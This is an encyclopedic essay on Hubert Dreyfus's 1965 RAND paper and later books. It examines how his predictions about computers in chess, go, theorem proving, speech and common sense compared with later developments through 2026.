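# Hubert Dreyfus's predictions of what computers can't do, and how they turned out

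## What Dreyfus predicted in 1965

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher best known for arguing that computers could not do most of what researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) expected of them. He taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1960s and later at the University of California, Berkeley. He first made the case at length in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a ninety-page paper for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in Santa Monica, California. Admirers and critics have since credited him with various predictions, some of which he did not make, so this section starts from his own words, with page references.

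### Symbolic AI and Simon's ten-year forecast

AI became a named field at a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956. For the next 25 years, most AI researchers worked on symbolic AI, writing programs that reason by applying explicit, human-written rules to symbols. As Brey explains in *Hubert Dreyfus* (2001), such a program handles the symbol "dog" purely by its form. It applies a rule when it finds the right string of characters, without needing to know what a dog is. Like all of today's AI, these programs ran on digital computers, which work in discrete, exactly defined steps.

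Dreyfus and his brother Stuart later recounted that by 1955 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders, had concluded that the strings of bits in a digital computer could stand for anything, including features of the real world as well as numbers. On 14 November 1957, Simon addressed a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell's *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) is the text of that speech. A heuristic is a rule of thumb for choosing which branches of a search a program should examine or drop.

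Simon told the diners that programmers could now give any large, fast computer intuition, insight and learning. Within ten years, he said, a digital computer would become world chess champion unless the rules barred it, discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. He also predicted that by then most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about such programs. In a passage that the blog Conversable Economist reprinted in *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he admitted that there were still very few successful programs of this kind.

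Gigerenzer and Goldstein report that psychologists and mathematicians heavily criticized the speech. RAND's own Richard Bellman replied in a *Letter to the Editor* (1958) with mock advice for aspiring prophets: "Never make negative predictions."

Burck (1964), in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a survey for the magazine *Fortune*, reported that Simon was still sure the forecast was justified, with three years to go. John Kelly of Bell Laboratories and Oliver Selfridge of MIT were more careful. They compared themselves to pioneers at the edge of a new continent who had so far tried their axes only on twigs. They allowed that the trees ahead might be miles thick, but they saw no river of molten lava, nothing that would make them give up on their tools. Burck also described a rival approach, the Perceptron of the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt. It was an early neural network, a system of many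 simple connected units that learns its connection strengths from examples instead of having them set by hand. Burck judged this approach the less productive one so far.

### From MIT to RAND

Dreyfus came to the subject through his students. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed* (2007), he recalled that people from MIT's AI laboratory came to his course on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger and told him that philosophers had failed to understand intelligence in two thousand years, while the laboratory was succeeding. Stuart Dreyfus worked with computers at RAND, and Brey writes that it was through him that RAND hired Hubert Dreyfus as a consultant to assess Newell and Simon's work. Hubert Dreyfus dated the invitation to 1963. He gave an informal talk at RAND in August 1964, and the paper followed in December 1965.

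RAND was partly responsible for the delay in releasing the paper. According to the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer hired Dreyfus expecting an impartial critic, and held the paper back for a while before deciding that an unwelcome conclusion was no reason to suppress it. Newell and Simon objected to its release.

### Four fields that stalled

Dreyfus began by reviewing AI's record. He wrote that AI kept repeating a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties" (p. 9), and he looked for this pattern in four fields.

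The success in games was a checkers program by Arthur Samuel of IBM, which was good enough to beat a former Connecticut champion. It searched the tree of possible moves and replies, which stays manageable in checkers because pieces block one another and captures are compulsory. In chess the tree grows much faster. A program at Los Alamos had played legal but weak chess on a reduced board in 1956. According to Dreyfus, the only improvement by 1965 was that machines could play on a full board, though still poorly (p. 10).

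Work on problem solving had followed the same pattern. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw had written the Logic Theorist, which proved 38 of 52 theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics. Their next program, the General Problem Solver, solved small puzzles by reducing the difference between its current state and the goal. By December 1962 Newell was conceding that most of the difficulties in organising such programs remained at least partly unsolved (p. 11). Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, had predicted in 1960 that machines would prove interesting theorems in number theory within three years. Dreyfus called this forecast "totally discredited" (p. 12). He also noted that a program by the logician Hao Wang had proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in under five minutes without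 heuristics.

Machine translation had cost the most, with five government agencies spending about $16 million on it in ten years. The early success was a 1954 mechanical dictionary that swapped words one at a time. Researchers had still not solved the problem of choosing the right word from context, and Anthony Oettinger, who had produced the dictionary, now called the outlook for high-quality automatic translation grim (pp. 12–14).

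Pattern recognition fits this account less well, because Dreyfus said there had been no simple early success in the field (p. 14). Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn hand-printed letters, but people still had to choose which features the programs looked at. The one partial exception was a program that recognised five letters. Dreyfus thought pattern recognition mattered most, because progress in the other three fields depended on it.

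Dreyfus saw that a decade of results from a few laboratories could not alone distinguish a temporary slowdown from a permanent limit. He asked (p. 18) whether the field faced a continuum, on which progress gets gradually harder, as accelerating does near the speed of light, or a break, like the one facing a man who climbs a tree to reach the moon. (Forty years later he credited a version of the joke to Stuart.) To show that it was a break, he needed an account of what people do that programs don't.

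### Three human abilities

Fringe consciousness is a background awareness that guides attention without being noticed itself. Dreyfus's example was a chess player whom Newell and Simon had asked to think aloud. The player begins, "Again I notice that one of his pieces is not defended, the Rook" (p. 20), and only then works through moves one by one. Dreyfus called working through the moves "counting out" and noticing the rook "zeroing in". Simon thought good heuristics explained the whole performance, which would mean that the player had already counted out quickly and unconsciously before noticing the rook. Dreyfus asked (p. 23) why the player would then stop at the rook and finish slowly and consciously. He also asked what the player would gain by switching to a conscious version of the same process if the unconscious count was poor. He concluded that zeroing in must be a different kind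 of process, in which cues from all over the board make one area look promising.

The dilemma does not rule out a digital computer that uses one computation to pick out promising areas and a quite different one to check them.

Essence/accident discrimination is the ability to see which features of a problem matter. Dreyfus took his evidence from Newell, Shaw and Simon's problem solver. To make it plan ahead, they had sorted its twelve logical operations into eight "essential" ones, which make large changes to a formula, and four "inessential" ones, which make small changes. The program first solved a simplified problem using the essential operations, then filled in the rest. Dreyfus pointed out that the programmers had identified the essential operations themselves, before the actual programming began (p. 28).

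Ambiguity tolerance lets people interpret a vague expression as precisely as the situation requires. "Stand near me" can mean anything from pressing up against the speaker, if said to a child in a crowd, to standing a mile away, if said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory (p. 34). Dreyfus drew here on Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a translation researcher who had used the sentence "The box was in the pen" to argue that translators rely on an unlimited stock of facts about the world. Dreyfus held that recognising a painting as a Cézanne by its likeness to a typical one takes all three abilities together (pp. 44–45).

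Dreyfus agreed that a computer would have to learn about the world before it could translate (p. 35). But he held that learning a language already requires the three abilities, so "an appeal to learning cannot be used to bypass the problems" (p. 37). He drew on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that if a teacher points at a table and says "brown", a child cannot tell whether the word describes the table's colour or shape, or is the table's own name, unless the two already share some goals and activities. The only language-learning program Dreyfus examined memorised pairs of nonsense syllables.

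### Only explicit information

Dreyfus admitted that these claims about how people think set no limit on how closely clever programs might approximate human results by other means (p. 65). He argued that the limit comes from the information itself, because digital computers can deal only with "determinate and discrete bits of information" (p. 66) and everyday life does not come in that form. In ordinary situations, therefore, "the computer cannot be given the information it is to process" (p. 67).

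Dreyfus used the example of betting on horses. A bettor can usually rely on the horse's age, its jockey and its past results, and Dreyfus granted that a computer with those facts might beat an average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may just have had a fight with the owner. A program that checks every such possibility never finishes its calculation, and one that excludes them in advance will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person (p. 68). He argued that problem solving leads to a regress, because a program that sorts the essential from the inessential needs a higher program to direct the sorting, and so on until a programmer steps in (pp. 70–71). He also found a circle in language. The meaning of each word depends on a context that the other words make up, so a machine that must settle every meaning exactly has nowhere to begin (pp. 71–72).

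Dreyfus's reasoning assumes that a digital computer must store each fact or meaning as a separate, exactly stated item. That is a fair description of symbolic AI in 1965, but it is not obviously true of digital computers in general, because a machine's exact steps need not correspond one to one with individual facts. Rosenblatt's Perceptron stored what it had learned in its connection strengths, and Dreyfus's bibliography lists nothing by Rosenblatt. Dreyfus nonetheless applied his conclusion to all digital computers.

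### Four areas, four forecasts

Dreyfus then sorted intelligent activity into four areas (p. 76) and made a forecast for each (p. 77).

| Area | His examples | Kind of program | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Associationistic: meaning and context play no part | Memory games, mazes by trial and error, word-by-word translation | Decision tree, list search | Programmable |
| II. Non-formal: depends on meaning and context that nobody has made explicit | Riddles, translating a natural language, recognising varied and distorted patterns | None | "totally intractable" |
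| III. Simple-formal: exact rules, few enough possibilities to calculate | Nim, checkers, theorems in decidable mathematics, reading a typed page | Algorithm, or a limit on the growth of the search tree | Programmable |
| IV. Complex-formal: exact rules, too many possibilities to exhaust | Chess, go, theorems in undecidable mathematics, complex patterns in noise | Heuristics that prune the search | Programmable to "only a small extent" |

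(Mathematics is decidable where a mechanical procedure can settle every question, and undecidable where none can.)

Dreyfus predicted that digital computers would never perform non-formal tasks. Armer had asked for milestones, clearly defined tasks that only people could then do but that machines might one day master. Dreyfus offered the non-formal activities of Area II and added, "We contend that such machines could not be digital computers" (p. 78).

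Dreyfus wavered on complex-formal tasks. In the body of the paper, he left a little room for computers to succeed at them, and he granted that his objection to a chess program was only practical, since a machine could in principle calculate the whole game (p. 68). In the summary at the front, he grouped these tasks with Area II and wrote that significant progress in both "must await computers of an entirely different sort" (p. iii).

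His sense of how close the limit lay also shifted. At the end of Part II, he wrote that only experiment could show how far faster machines and better programs would get, but that the recent slowdown suggested "the boundary may be near" (p. 64). By page 84, he wrote that current difficulties suggested "the boundary is near" and that continued optimism bordered on self-delusion. In the twenty pages between, he argued that a limit exists but offered no new evidence of how far off it was. He never gave a date for reaching it or said how much a small extent would be. According to Brey, Simon predicted in the same year that by 1985 computers would perform any task that people could, a forecast that, unlike Dreyfus's, could be checked on a known date.

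### The brain, the alchemists and the partnership

Dreyfus himself raised the objection that the brain is a physical device governed by physics and chemistry, so a digital computer could simulate it by solving the equations that describe it. He accepted that "in principle, a digital computer can simulate any physical information processing system" (p. 62), but denied that this showed anything about how people think. A computer can calculate step by step how a chemical solution reaches equilibrium, but the liquid itself goes through no such steps (p. 60). He also dismissed simulating the brain as impossible in practice, because nobody knew its equations and because solving the equations for even the simplest reaction "would take a prohibitive amount of time" (p. 62). In a footnote he added that intelligence might also depend on having a body, but declined to defend that idea there (p. 59).

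This concession weakens Dreyfus's argument more than he acknowledged. If a digital computer could in principle match human behaviour by simulating a brain, then digital computers are not inherently incapable of non-formal tasks. The obstacles are ignorance of the brain and insufficient speed, neither of which has to be permanent.

Dreyfus looked to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, for machines that might do better. Shannon had said that translation and pattern recognition "may require a different type of computer than any we have today", one that worked naturally with patterns, concepts and vague similarities (p. 75). Ten pages later, Dreyfus claimed that they must require one. Shannon imagined a machine whose individual components had no simple, easily described function. This describes today's neural networks fairly well, but they run on digital computers.

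Dreyfus made the same point about tools with the paper's title. Alchemists had distilled mercury from what looked like dirt, and this early success kept them trying for centuries to turn lead into gold (p. 84). He noted that people did eventually get gold from lead, but only after they had left alchemy for chemistry and nuclear physics (p. 86).

Dreyfus saw non-digital machines as a hope for the long run. He conceded that nobody could refute researchers who preferred to keep working on digital machines until then, but for the short run he advised pairing people with computers (pp. 82–85), as Bar-Hillel and Oettinger had already proposed. The person would do the zeroing in and the machine the counting out. A chess player with that kind of help "would be a formidable opponent" (p. 82). In a machine shop, a person could structure the scheduling problem and leave the details to the computer.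 A human translator could make good use of a mechanical dictionary.

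## Chess, go and theorem proving, 1966 to 2026

In 1965, Dreyfus wrote that "no chess program can play even amateur chess" (p. 10), adding that the world championship Simon had forecast was only two years away. He was describing the programs of 1965 and criticizing Simon, but critics have treated the sentence as a prediction ever since.

His actual forecasts about chess, elsewhere in the paper, don't fit together well. He argued that a program has to drop some branches to keep the search tree small, and will sometimes drop the one with the winning combination, so "there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot" (p. 67). On the next page, he conceded that for chess this was only a practical objection.

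A few pages later Dreyfus made a stronger argument about chess programs, which have to evaluate the positions they reach, for instance by determining whether a piece is in danger. This depends on what defends the piece, who is ahead and whether a capture would uncover a check, and some of these factors depend in turn on which pieces are in danger. If the programmer cuts the definition of danger short, the program plays crudely, but refining it further eventually creates a loop, and then the program cannot play at all (p. 74). Dreyfus wrote that the program's limits then become "a matter of principle rather than simply of practice" (p. 73). He admitted that he didn't know how refined the definition had to be for good or even mediocre chess.

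Together with his forecast that computers would manage complex-formal tasks to "only a small extent", these passages amount to a prediction that digital computers would not get far with chess in practice. He never said that no computer could ever play good chess.

### The ten-year-old

The best-known version of Dreyfus's supposed prediction is that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. It grew out of a single game in October 1960, in which, Dreyfus reported, a ten-year-old novice beat Newell, Shaw and Simon's program in 35 moves (p. 6). *The New Yorker* repeated the story in June 1966, in an item that Afflictor reprints in *No Computer Developed In The Intervening Years Has Failed To Play A*. After listing Simon's forecasts, it summed up Dreyfus's paper as arguing that computers "can't, and won't".

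Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, point out that this summary is ambiguous. It was correct if it meant that computers would not become champion within Simon's ten years, but wrong if it meant that they never would. They found that by 1997 journalists were reporting that Dreyfus had "bluntly asserted" that no computer would ever beat a child of ten. The chess blogger billwall repeats the claim as fact in *MacHack Attack*.

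Dreyfus's account of computer chess in 1965 was roughly accurate. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, a program by Alan Kotok and other MIT students could beat amateurs by 1962, though billwall describes these opponents as beginners. Kuck (1968), in *R68-23 The Greenblatt Chess Program*, wrote that earlier programs had played a reduced game, parts of the game or a weak full game. The program he was reviewing, which came from Dreyfus's own university, changed this.

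### Mac Hack

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer at MIT, started work on Mac Hack in November 1966. billwall writes that Marvin Minsky, Greenblatt's thesis adviser and a leading figure in the field, warned him that he had little hope of progress. Greenblatt gave the program about fifty heuristics. It considered at most 15 moves for itself and 15 replies, then nine moves at each of the next two steps. Dreyfus had criticised this kind of pruning for discarding good moves.

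Sources give Mac Hack's rating as anything from 1239 to 1529, mostly because they refer to different dates. Chess for All Ages' *That 'History-Making Tournament'* (2017) traces the ratings published in *Chess Life*. In January 1967, the program drew one game and lost four at its first tournament, which earned it a provisional 1239. The June supplement listed it at 1338, and a later list that year at 1493, also provisional. The Computer History Museum's figure of 1400 falls between those two. billwall gives 1529 for the end of 1968, close to the 1523 that Greenblatt remembered, according to ChessBase. Greenblatt also mentioned 1820, which was the program's performance in its best single tournament. The average American tournament player was rated around 1500, so Mac Hack went from weak to average in about two years.

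Dreyfus played Mac Hack VI in 1967 and lost in 37 moves, according to the game list in *Mac Hack VI (Computer)*. Seymour Papert, a mathematician in MIT's AI group, took credit for arranging the game, while a recollection on the Chessprogramming wiki says his colleague Gerald Sussman brought Dreyfus over. Simon called the game "a real cliffhanger between two woodpushers". Dreyfus found a move that threatened the program's queen, but the program kept him in check until it could force an exchange of queens, and later checkmated him in the middle of the board. Dreyfus described himself as a rank amateur in his 1972 book, and in *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), a chess coach who went through the moves calls him a beginner. His defeat is therefore evidence of how quickly programs had passed the beginner's level, but weak evidence of anything else.

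SIGART, a newsletter for computer scientists working on AI, reprinted the game with Dreyfus's phrase about amateur chess as the only comment. Dreyfus protested that he had stated a fact and predicted nothing. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, asked whether Dreyfus would have written the sentence had he known that a strong program was about to appear. The question is fair because Dreyfus had used the weakness of existing programs as evidence that "the boundary is near".

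Papert then pressed Dreyfus on whether Mac Hack counted as a "significant" development. If it did, Dreyfus's method had already misled him once, and nobody could tell when else to trust it. If it did not, because it was not a world champion, then the limit he set for computers was above the level of most human players, and researchers who hoped only for ordinary human competence were not deluding themselves.

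### Papert's numbers

Much of Papert's memo is abuse, but its main criticism has held up. Papert objected that Dreyfus asked whether computers could play chess, when he should have asked how well they could play and on how big a machine. He wrote that Dreyfus's theory of computation had no number between "twenty" and "enormous". Even if the failures of the early 1960s showed that the tasks were too much for the machines of the time, that would leave open whether a machine with a thousand or a million times the capacity could do them.

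Papert took 30 as a plausible number of legal moves in a chess position and 7 for checkers. A program that looks *n* half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's turn) then has 30ⁿ sequences to consider in chess and 7ⁿ in checkers. For six half-moves, that is 729 million sequences in chess and 117,649 in checkers.

A program does not have to examine every position. Suppose it has found a move that keeps the game level, then finds that another move lets the opponent win a rook. It can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies, because they can't make that move any better. This method, called alpha-beta pruning, always picks a move as good as the one a full search would pick. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, the number of final positions it must examine for an even *n* falls from *b*ⁿ to 2*b*ⁿᐟ² − 1, where *b* is the number of legal moves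 in each position.

| Six half-moves ahead | Chess | Checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 729,000,000 | 117,649 |
| Ideal alpha-beta pruning | 53,999 | 685 |

With ideal pruning, searching chess takes less computation than searching checkers does without it. The search still grows exponentially, but the same computation reaches about twice as deep. Dreyfus had written that all current heuristics either excluded some possibly good moves or left open the risk of exponential growth (p. 20). He was right, but this did not establish how deep a program could search before that growth made going deeper impractical. According to billwall, the program that lost to the ten-year-old already used alpha-beta search.

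The rest of the improvement came from faster hardware, whose effect on search Dreyfus did not calculate. Mac Hack examined about ten positions a second. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that played the world champion in 1997, examined about 200 million, enough to go through all 729 million sequences in under four seconds. In three minutes, at 30 moves a position, it could have searched seven half-moves ahead exhaustively, or thirteen with ideal pruning.

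Papert also found an arithmetical error in Dreyfus's argument. Dreyfus had said that checkers programs succeeded because they could explore all possibilities up to twenty moves ahead (p. 19). Papert replied that even with five legal moves a turn, this would mean over 32 trillion sequences, and one game would take centuries. Checkers programs were winning without searching every possibility, so Dreyfus had no good reason to put checkers and chess in different areas. A team led by the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer worked out the result of perfect play in checkers in 2007, ten years after Deep Blue's match.

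### Deep Blue and the goalposts

Deep Blue won its six-game match against Garry Kasparov by beating him in the last game on 11 May 1997. The next evening, Dreyfus appeared on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer with Daniel Dennett, a Tufts philosopher who was much more hopeful about AI. Dreyfus called the result a significant achievement in a domain cut off from everyday life, and added that everybody had known computers would eventually win at chess. Dennett accused him of moving the goalposts. He said Dreyfus had been sure thirty years earlier that no machine could ever play chess, and had written so in his book.

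Dreyfus answered that he had put up with this story for 35 years. He said the sentence about amateur chess described the state of computer chess in 1965, and that he had said from the beginning that computers could "in principle" play world-champion chess.

Dennett was wrong to attribute the "never" to Dreyfus's 1965 paper. In it, Dreyfus writes that any problem with explicit data and rules can be solved on a digital computer (p. 70) and that chess is completely defined (p. 69). Martin and Williams point out that these two passages together imply that a computer can in principle play chess. They also report that Dennett was still attributing the "never" to Dreyfus in a BBC interview in 2017.

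But Dreyfus described his earlier position selectively. "In principle" referred to calculating the whole game, which no machine can do, and he left out everything he had written about what computers could do in practice. He had listed chess among "uncomputable games" in his table, and had said in his summary that significant progress would have to wait for computers of an entirely different sort. Deep Blue was a digital computer, and it won without calculating the whole game.

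Not everyone had expected computers to win at chess. In 1989 Kasparov, asked whether a computer would one day be world champion, answered "Ridiculous!", in an interview translated in *Chess and Computers*. Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984) had written in *Mindless Machines* that no program using rules extracted from experts "will ever surpass those experts", and chess was one of their main examples. The international master David Levy had just beaten the computer champion, Cray Blitz, by four games to none. He had concluded that a human world champion's defeat, which came in 1997, was a lot further away than he had thought.

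The brothers could reasonably defend their theory of expertise by replying that Deep Blue won mainly by speed, with the experts' rules playing a smaller part. The forecast about chess was still wrong, because the 1965 paper had treated counting out as the method that would fail. Deep Blue also avoided the problem of defining danger. Its designers could accept an imperfect measure of a position because a search a dozen half-moves deep played out many of the pins and discovered attacks that the measure might miss.

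Martin and Williams add that Deep Blue used expert judgement without anyone turning it into rules, which Dreyfus had not foreseen. It stored 700,000 grandmaster games and gave a bonus to moves that strong players had often made, and won with, in the same position. The stored games could help only while their positions kept recurring, so they mattered mainly in the opening.

### Go, and a learned sense of promising moves

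Computers took longer to master go than chess. A go position has around 250 legal moves, and nobody had written a good rule for telling who was ahead. Of the games Dreyfus mentioned, go fitted his argument best. His table listed both chess and go as requiring "global intuition and detailed counting out" (p. 76).

AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the leading professional Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver et al., 2016) explains its design. DeepMind trained a neural network on some 30 million positions from games by strong players until it could suggest likely moves, then improved it by having it play against itself. It trained a separate network to estimate who would win from a given position. During a game, the program searched ahead, concentrating on the moves that the networks rated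 highly.

Its successor, AlphaZero, was given only the rules of chess, go and the Japanese game shogi, and learned to play them by playing itself. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) reports a thousand-game chess match against Stockfish, then one of the strongest conventional programs. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six. It examined about 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, but made up for the difference by choosing better which positions to examine.

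Dreyfus was right that zeroing in is very useful and that programmers would struggle to write it down as rules, but he was wrong to think that a digital computer could not do it.

Later work has blurred the contrast between counting out and instant judgement. Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a network to pick chess moves without search, and it reached a grandmaster's rating in fast online games against people. It had learned from positions that Stockfish had scored by searching, so its instant judgements depended on a good deal of earlier counting out. Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, examined the network that suggests moves in Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. They found internal signals for moves it would make later in the line, and in a set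 of tactical puzzles they could read off the right move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found traces of positions up to seven moves ahead, though the distance varied a lot between positions.

Dreyfus asked why a player who had been counting out unconsciously would stop at the undefended rook and finish consciously. In these programs, the switch happens because the network runs through a fixed number of steps and must then output a move suggestion, while the search can continue for as long as the clock allows. This doesn't prove that people work the same way, but it shows that a quick process that includes some looking ahead can hand over to a slower one, which Dreyfus had thought made little sense.

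The networks have also learned things that experts did not know. Schut and colleagues extracted patterns from AlphaZero's chess network that were rare in human play (*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, 2025). They showed four top grandmasters example positions with AlphaZero's moves, and all four got better at solving new positions of the same kind.

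### Players paired with machines

Dreyfus's advice to pair players with machines worked for a time. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov asked what would happen if people and machines played as partners. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of the two, such teams beat even the strongest machines playing alone. According to the account quoted in Laboratorium's *Passages to Ponder, Chess Edition* (2010), the chess supercomputer Hydra was no match for a strong player with a fairly weak laptop.

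The winners, however, were two American amateurs with three computers. Their chess judgment was no better than that of the grandmasters they beat, but they were skilled at steering the machines and comparing their suggestions. Dreyfus had in mind a rather different division of labour, in which the person spots the promising area and the machine works out the details. The partnership's advantage also faded as programs improved. Today, a player who overrules a top program is far more likely to choose a worse move than a better one.

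### Theorem proving

On theorem proving, Dreyfus was at his best when correcting other people's exaggerated claims. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby had praised Gelernter's geometry program for proving that an isosceles triangle has two equal angles, using a proof that he said the greatest mathematicians had missed for two thousand years. Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, around the year 300 (p. 5).

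Dreyfus predicted that computers would prove theorems in decidable mathematics but make little headway in undecidable mathematics, where no mechanical procedure can settle every question. As Papert noted, people face the same limit. A mathematician needs only a proof of the theorem at hand, not a procedure that settles every question, and a computer can check a fully written-out proof step by step.

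In 1996 a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory proved the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra that had been open since the 1930s. The program used symbolic search, with no neural network. The theorem was new, and people had tried and failed to prove it, though it is debatable whether it was important enough to fulfil Simon's forecast.

More recent systems divide the work much as AlphaZero does. DeepMind's AlphaProof, which solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, used a neural network to suggest proof steps in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every line of a proof. Lean rejected invalid steps, so the network's wrong guesses could not end up in a finished proof.

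Papert had used Fermat's conjecture as his example of something nobody knew to be true or false, and Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s without AI. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, stayed open until 2026. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with its model Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

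Alpöge guided the approach only up to a point, after which "Claude far outpaced me", as Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. His account therefore only partly resembles the partnership Dreyfus recommended, in which a person chooses the direction and a machine fills in the details.

Simon had expected a computer to become chess champion and to prove an important theorem by 1967. The chess champion came 30 years late. The theorem came 29 years late if the Robbins conjecture counts, and 59 years late if the theorem must be on the scale of the Riemann hypothesis. Dreyfus was right to doubt those dates, but he had also forecast that digital computers would manage such tasks only to a small extent. They now play chess and go better than anyone alive and have proved a conjecture that mathematicians had failed to prove for more than a century.

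## Language, common sense and bodily skill, 1972 to 2026

Dreyfus's firmest forecast was about non-formal tasks, such as using language. Chess was never central to his case. In 1965 he called non-formal tasks "totally intractable" for digital computers. *What Computers Can't Do* (Dreyfus, 1972) repeated the phrase and defended the claim at book length, though it moved these tasks from Area II to Area IV in his classification of tasks. He issued new editions in 1979 and 1992, and in the 1992 edition he was arguing about a different kind of program.

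### Four assumptions

Dreyfus thought that AI researchers stayed hopeful through years of slow progress because they took four things for granted (pp. 67–69). One was the biological assumption that the brain, at some level, works by something like on/off switches. He answered with evidence from neurophysiology. A nerve cell does fire in an all-or-nothing way, but the rate of firing seemed to carry the information, and a rate can vary continuously.

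The psychological assumption is that the mind applies formal rules to bits of information, whether or not people notice. Dreyfus objected that if applying a rule always requires another rule, the mind can never apply any rule.

The more modest epistemological assumption is that a formal system can express whatever people know, even if they follow no rules themselves, so a machine could match their behaviour by its own method. Dreyfus thought this rested on an ontological assumption, that the world consists of logically independent facts.

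Dreyfus wrote that even a digital brain might be a large net of randomly connected neurons, like Rosenblatt's perceptrons. A computer could simulate such a net, but the simulation would be "in no sense a heuristic program" (p. 71), so it would give Simon and Minsky no reason for optimism.

### A box in a pen

Bar-Hillel's sentence "The box was in the pen" comes from a story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and both are nouns, so grammar doesn't settle which is meant. Readers choose the playpen at once because they know roughly how big these things are. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could do the same, except by a trick that would fail on the next example. He thought it hopeless to give the machine an encyclopedia, since the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite.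 Minsky suggested building in enough everyday geometry for the program to treat a box inside a fountain pen as unlikely.

Dreyfus thought Bar-Hillel had claimed too much. If translation needed only facts, a machine could derive new ones from a limited stock, and better storage might one day let it find the relevant ones in time (p. 129). So he added that if someone whispers the sentence in a James Bond film, the pen may well be a fountain pen. The usual sizes of boxes and pens are the same, but the situation changes how a listener interprets them.

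A program therefore has to recognise the situation, which brings back the original difficulty. Any number of features might matter, such as how many people are present, the temperature or the day of the week. To pick out the relevant ones, the program must identify the broader situation, which it can do only from further features (pp. 132–133). Dreyfus thought that the broadest context for people is human life itself, which they don't have to recognise because they are already living it. They carry over a sense of what mattered a moment ago and adjust it as they go.

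Dreyfus considered whether a machine could start as children do, and wrote that giving it some inborn reflexes and "letting the computer learn might be a way out" (p. 134). But he said nobody in AI was trying this, and he couldn't see how a child gets from fixed responses to flexible ones. In his conclusion he left the question open (p. 202) and aimed his argument at programs that were supposed to have adult intelligence from the start. He also granted, in a letter to *The New York Review of Books*, that a catalogue of AI's failures does not prove intelligent machines impossible.

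Dreyfus was less careful elsewhere in the book. He wrote that experience not yet divided into definite objects was "by definition, out of bounds for a digital computer" (p. 209), and he again placed his long-term hopes in "nondigital automata" (p. 216).

### Why a body

Dreyfus mentioned the body only in a footnote in 1965, but gave it a chapter in his 1972 book. He argued that people recognise things by starting with a loose expectation of the whole, which then shapes how the details look. A hazy film on an apple looks like dust if we think the apple is wax, and like moisture if we think it is fresh. Someone who reaches for water but sips milk by mistake tastes neither for a moment, until they form the right expectation.

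Following the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, Dreyfus located these expectations in the body. To feel silk, for instance, a person has to learn to move the hand in a certain way. A digital computer has no body, so it must build up the whole from separate details, and he thought it would fail at this with any complex pattern.

Dreyfus's main example was speech. Listeners hear the same sound waves as different speech sounds depending on what they expect the speaker to mean, so he concluded that further progress towards a machine that takes dictation was "unlikely" (p. 150). This is one of his clearest predictions, and it was wrong, since ordinary phones now take dictation.

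In the same chapter, Dreyfus quoted Simon's view that machines would acquire a flexible "central nervous system" long before they had flexible senses and limbs. Dreyfus suspected that machines could not develop in this order, because abstract thought might depend on bodily skill. Simon was right about the order, since programs without limbs now hold conversations and prove theorems.

### Common sense by hand

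Around 1970, AI's best-known successes were in tiny artificial settings. Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU, written at MIT, obeyed typed English commands about a set of simulated blocks. Researchers hoped to enlarge such settings step by step until they covered the real world. Dreyfus (1992) recalled in *What Computers Still Can't Do* that the trouble began when researchers tried to write programs that could understand children's stories, because the programs lacked the common sense of a four-year-old.

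Researchers came to call this the common-sense knowledge problem. A machine needs the background knowledge that people use without stating it, and must find the relevant part at the right moment. Minsky had said in the 1960s that researchers would mostly solve the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation, but in 1982 he told a reporter that it was "one of the hardest science has ever undertaken".

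Dreyfus held that much of common sense is know-how rather than facts. He took an example from the anthropologist Pierre Bourdieu, who had described a society where returning an identical gift at once is an insult. A good return gift must be different and must come later, but how different and how much later depends on the occasion. People who grew up in the culture simply know what is appropriate. They can even invent a new kind of gift that everyone accepts as right, which a list of the existing customs would not have predicted.

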